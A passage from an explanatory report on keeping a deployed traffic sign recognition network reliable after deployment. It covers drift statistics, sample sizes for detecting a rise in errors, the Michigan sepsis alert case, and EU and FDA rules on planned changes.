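New attacks and changes to outside components are harder to track because they originate elsewhere. A newly published attack can suddenly lower the known robust accuracy. Berghoff and colleagues note that software frameworks and pretrained networks can contain bugs or backdoors, and that up to 30% of the labels in an existing data set may be wrong. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper, describes an imaginary hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm threshold. An update makes the first system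 more accurate for elderly patients, but the second may now miss emergencies because its developers never tested it with the new ratings. The sign reader has the same problem if its map supplier starts filling gaps with readings from other cars.

### Monitoring the sign reader on the road

Monitoring can work in four steps, from automatic checks on every picture to human checks on a few.

1. *Input checks* compare each picture with the application domain. The car measures brightness, sharpness and dirt on the lens, and switches the sign reader off if the values are outside the permitted range.
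2. *Output plausibility checks* look for answers that are unlikely to be right, such as a limit of 130 in a town, a limit that changes from one video frame to the next, or a disagreement with the map.
3. *Drift statistics* compare the whole fleet's inputs and outputs with those in the test. The cars can send counts instead of pictures, which saves data and protects privacy.
4. *Labelled samples* are pictures from the road for which someone has established the right answer. Only this step measures the error rate directly.

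Owotogbe and colleagues want the audit to record what the provider monitors, how often, and which change should lead to an investigation. They also want someone to check an automatic alert before treating it as evidence of lower robustness. For that check, the car has to log the network version and settings along with the inputs and outputs. Only 29 of the 128 practitioners in their survey had monitored robustness after deployment.

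One common drift statistic is the *population stability index*. If *pᵢ* is the share of category *i* in the test and *qᵢ* its share now, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The population stability index is zero if nothing has changed. Banks use it to monitor credit scores and often treat a value above 0.25 as a large change. With a billion signs a year, even a trivial change is statistically significant, so the provider should base its alarm on the size of the change.

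### Why unlabelled pictures don't give the error rate

Suppose there are only two speed limits, 30 and 80, and branches hide the first digit on one sign in ten. The network reads all of these as 80. In the test, 20% of all signs were 30s, so hidden 30s made up 2% of the signs and the error rate was 2%. A year later, the cars report different shares:

| What the camera sees | Share in the test | Share now |
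|---|---|---|
| A legible 30 | 18% | 45% |
| A legible 80 | 72% | 45% |
| A sign with its first digit hidden | 10% | 10% |

The index is 0.37, which is a large change, but its effect on the error rate depends on its cause. If the cars are driving more in towns, and branches hide 30s there as often as they hide 80s elsewhere, then half of the hidden signs are 30s and the error rate has risen to 5%. If the additional 30s are in towns that trim their hedges, then four out of five hidden signs are still 80s and the error rate is still 2%. The pictures are identical in both cases, so the provider cannot determine which is true by analyzing them.

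Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in general in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if the provider knows everything about the original data, including the labels, and everything about the new pictures except their labels, they can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new pictures only if further assumptions about the change fix how likely each label is for each picture. No single method can therefore work for every kind of change.

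A provider willing to make such assumptions can still get a useful estimate. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses the network's confidence. If the network misread 0.2% of the test signs, the provider finds the confidence level that 0.2% of the test pictures fell below. If 0.6% of the new pictures fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 0.6%. In their experiments, which included artificial disturbances and new subgroups, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But for the hidden digits, the method gives the same estimate whether the true rate is 2% or 5%. The method is good for warning the provider of a problem, but it can't show that the sign reader still meets its target.

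### Noticing that errors have doubled

The provider therefore needs labelled samples. Suppose it wants to notice if the error rate on partly covered signs doubles from *p₀* = 0.2% to *p₁* = 0.4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. These two choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations, so the usual approximation gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}000$$

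In 4,000 labelled cases, the provider should expect eight errors at the old error rate and 16 if that rate has doubled. If it raises the alarm at 13 or more errors, it has an 81% chance of detecting a doubling and a 6% chance of a false alarm. It can't match both target percentages exactly because errors come in whole numbers.

Labelling 4,000 pictures takes one person about 11 hours at ten seconds each. Only 2% of signs are partly covered, so finding those 4,000 would mean looking through 200,000 random pictures, which takes more than 550 hours. Software can preselect pictures, but the provider shouldn't take only those on which the network was unsure, because that would miss the signs that the network misread with confidence. If a person can't read the sign either, the correct label has to come from the road authority's records.

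A provider that repeats the check every month has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm a year. After an alarm, it makes sense to label a second sample before recalling anything, especially as an error rate of 0.4% would still be below the 0.5% target.

### The sepsis alert in Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert used a model from the software company Epic Systems that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The model is simpler than a neural network, but it also learned from past data. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis and led to spurious alerts.

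*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after the first Covid-19 cases. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and these figures don't show that it had. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been right. As with the hidden digits, the count alone can't show whether the increase came from sicker patients or a less accurate model. Switching the alert off was still defensible, because staff can respond to only so many alerts, even accurate ones.

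University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that complaints from nurses led to the pause. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making such reports easy to submit and telling the people who submit them what happened next. The carmaker could follow this advice, starting with a button for reporting a wrong speed limit. Many drivers won't notice an error or bother to report it, so their reports can't replace the labelled sample, but the reports may reveal a problem that nobody thought to monitor.

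### What to repeat after a change

Owotogbe and colleagues call for a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, and each one should identify which earlier conclusions the change may have affected. For the sign reader, the provider could decide as follows:

| Change | Failure analysis | Tests | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Keep | Compare with the old version; repeat attack tests | Check the comparison |
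| Retraining or fine-tuning | Check for new kinds of error | Repeat all | Review the new results |
| New camera | Repeat | Repeat all, including the fog detector's | Repeat |
| New country or season | Extend | Add tests for the new conditions | Audit the new claim |
| New source for the map | Repeat the part on the map check | Repeat the map check's tests | Review that part |
| New attack | Reconsider who could use it | Repeat attack tests | Reopen any claim about attacks |
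| Larger fleet | Recalculate the target | Repeat if the old result misses the new target | Review the verdict |
| Confirmed rise in errors | Update the error rates | Repeat for the affected disturbance | Suspend the claim if the target is in doubt |

Comparing a compressed network with the original needs few labels or none. The new version can misread a sign only if the old version also misread it or the two versions disagree, so

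$$\text{new error rate} \le \text{old error rate} + \text{rate of disagreement}$$

At 97.5% confidence, the old version's error rate is at most 0.41%. If both versions give the same answer on about 4,200 new covered signs, their rate of disagreement is at most 0.09%, also at 97.5% confidence. The compressed network then meets the 0.5% target with 95% confidence overall, without anyone labeling the new pictures. The new signs must come from the same conditions as the original test. The method is less useful after retraining, which usually changes too many answers.

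### Planned changes in European and American rules

Regulators also have to decide which changes need a new assessment. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs one after a *substantial modification*. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's version of the amended text, defines this as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider's first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act also requires *post-market monitoring*, in which providers collect and review experience from use to find out whether they must act immediately. The definition of this monitoring sets no sample size and no error rate at which a provider must act.

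CERRE shows how hard it is to apply the first definition. In one example, a retailer regularly retrains a system that screens job applications on the latest twelve months of data. Retraining may slightly change how well the system works for different groups. Whether such a change is substantial depends heavily on what the provider foresaw in the first assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, so providers have an incentive to foresee as much as possible. CERRE wants the Commission's planned guidelines to include criteria and lists of examples, and notes that a new assessment need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect.

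The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for more detail in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

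Both approaches exempt planned changes from a new review, but they differ in who checks the plan. Under the AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, so they can write a broad plan and also approve it. In the American procedure, the regulator checks the plan before the first change. This is better for robustness claims, because a vague plan such as "regular improvements to the network" would exempt almost any change.

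Neither set of rules applies directly to the sign reader. Carmakers must instead follow UN Regulation No. 156, which requires them to check whether a software update affects any approved system. The provider could still adopt the American format. Its plan might allow one retraining a year with pictures from the same camera and country, and at most ten errors on 3,500 new signs. It might also require the provider to keep version 4.2 ready in case the new version fails.

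The plan should also limit the number of attempts. If the provider trains five networks that all just miss the target and tests each on different signs, there is about an 18% chance that at least one passes by luck.
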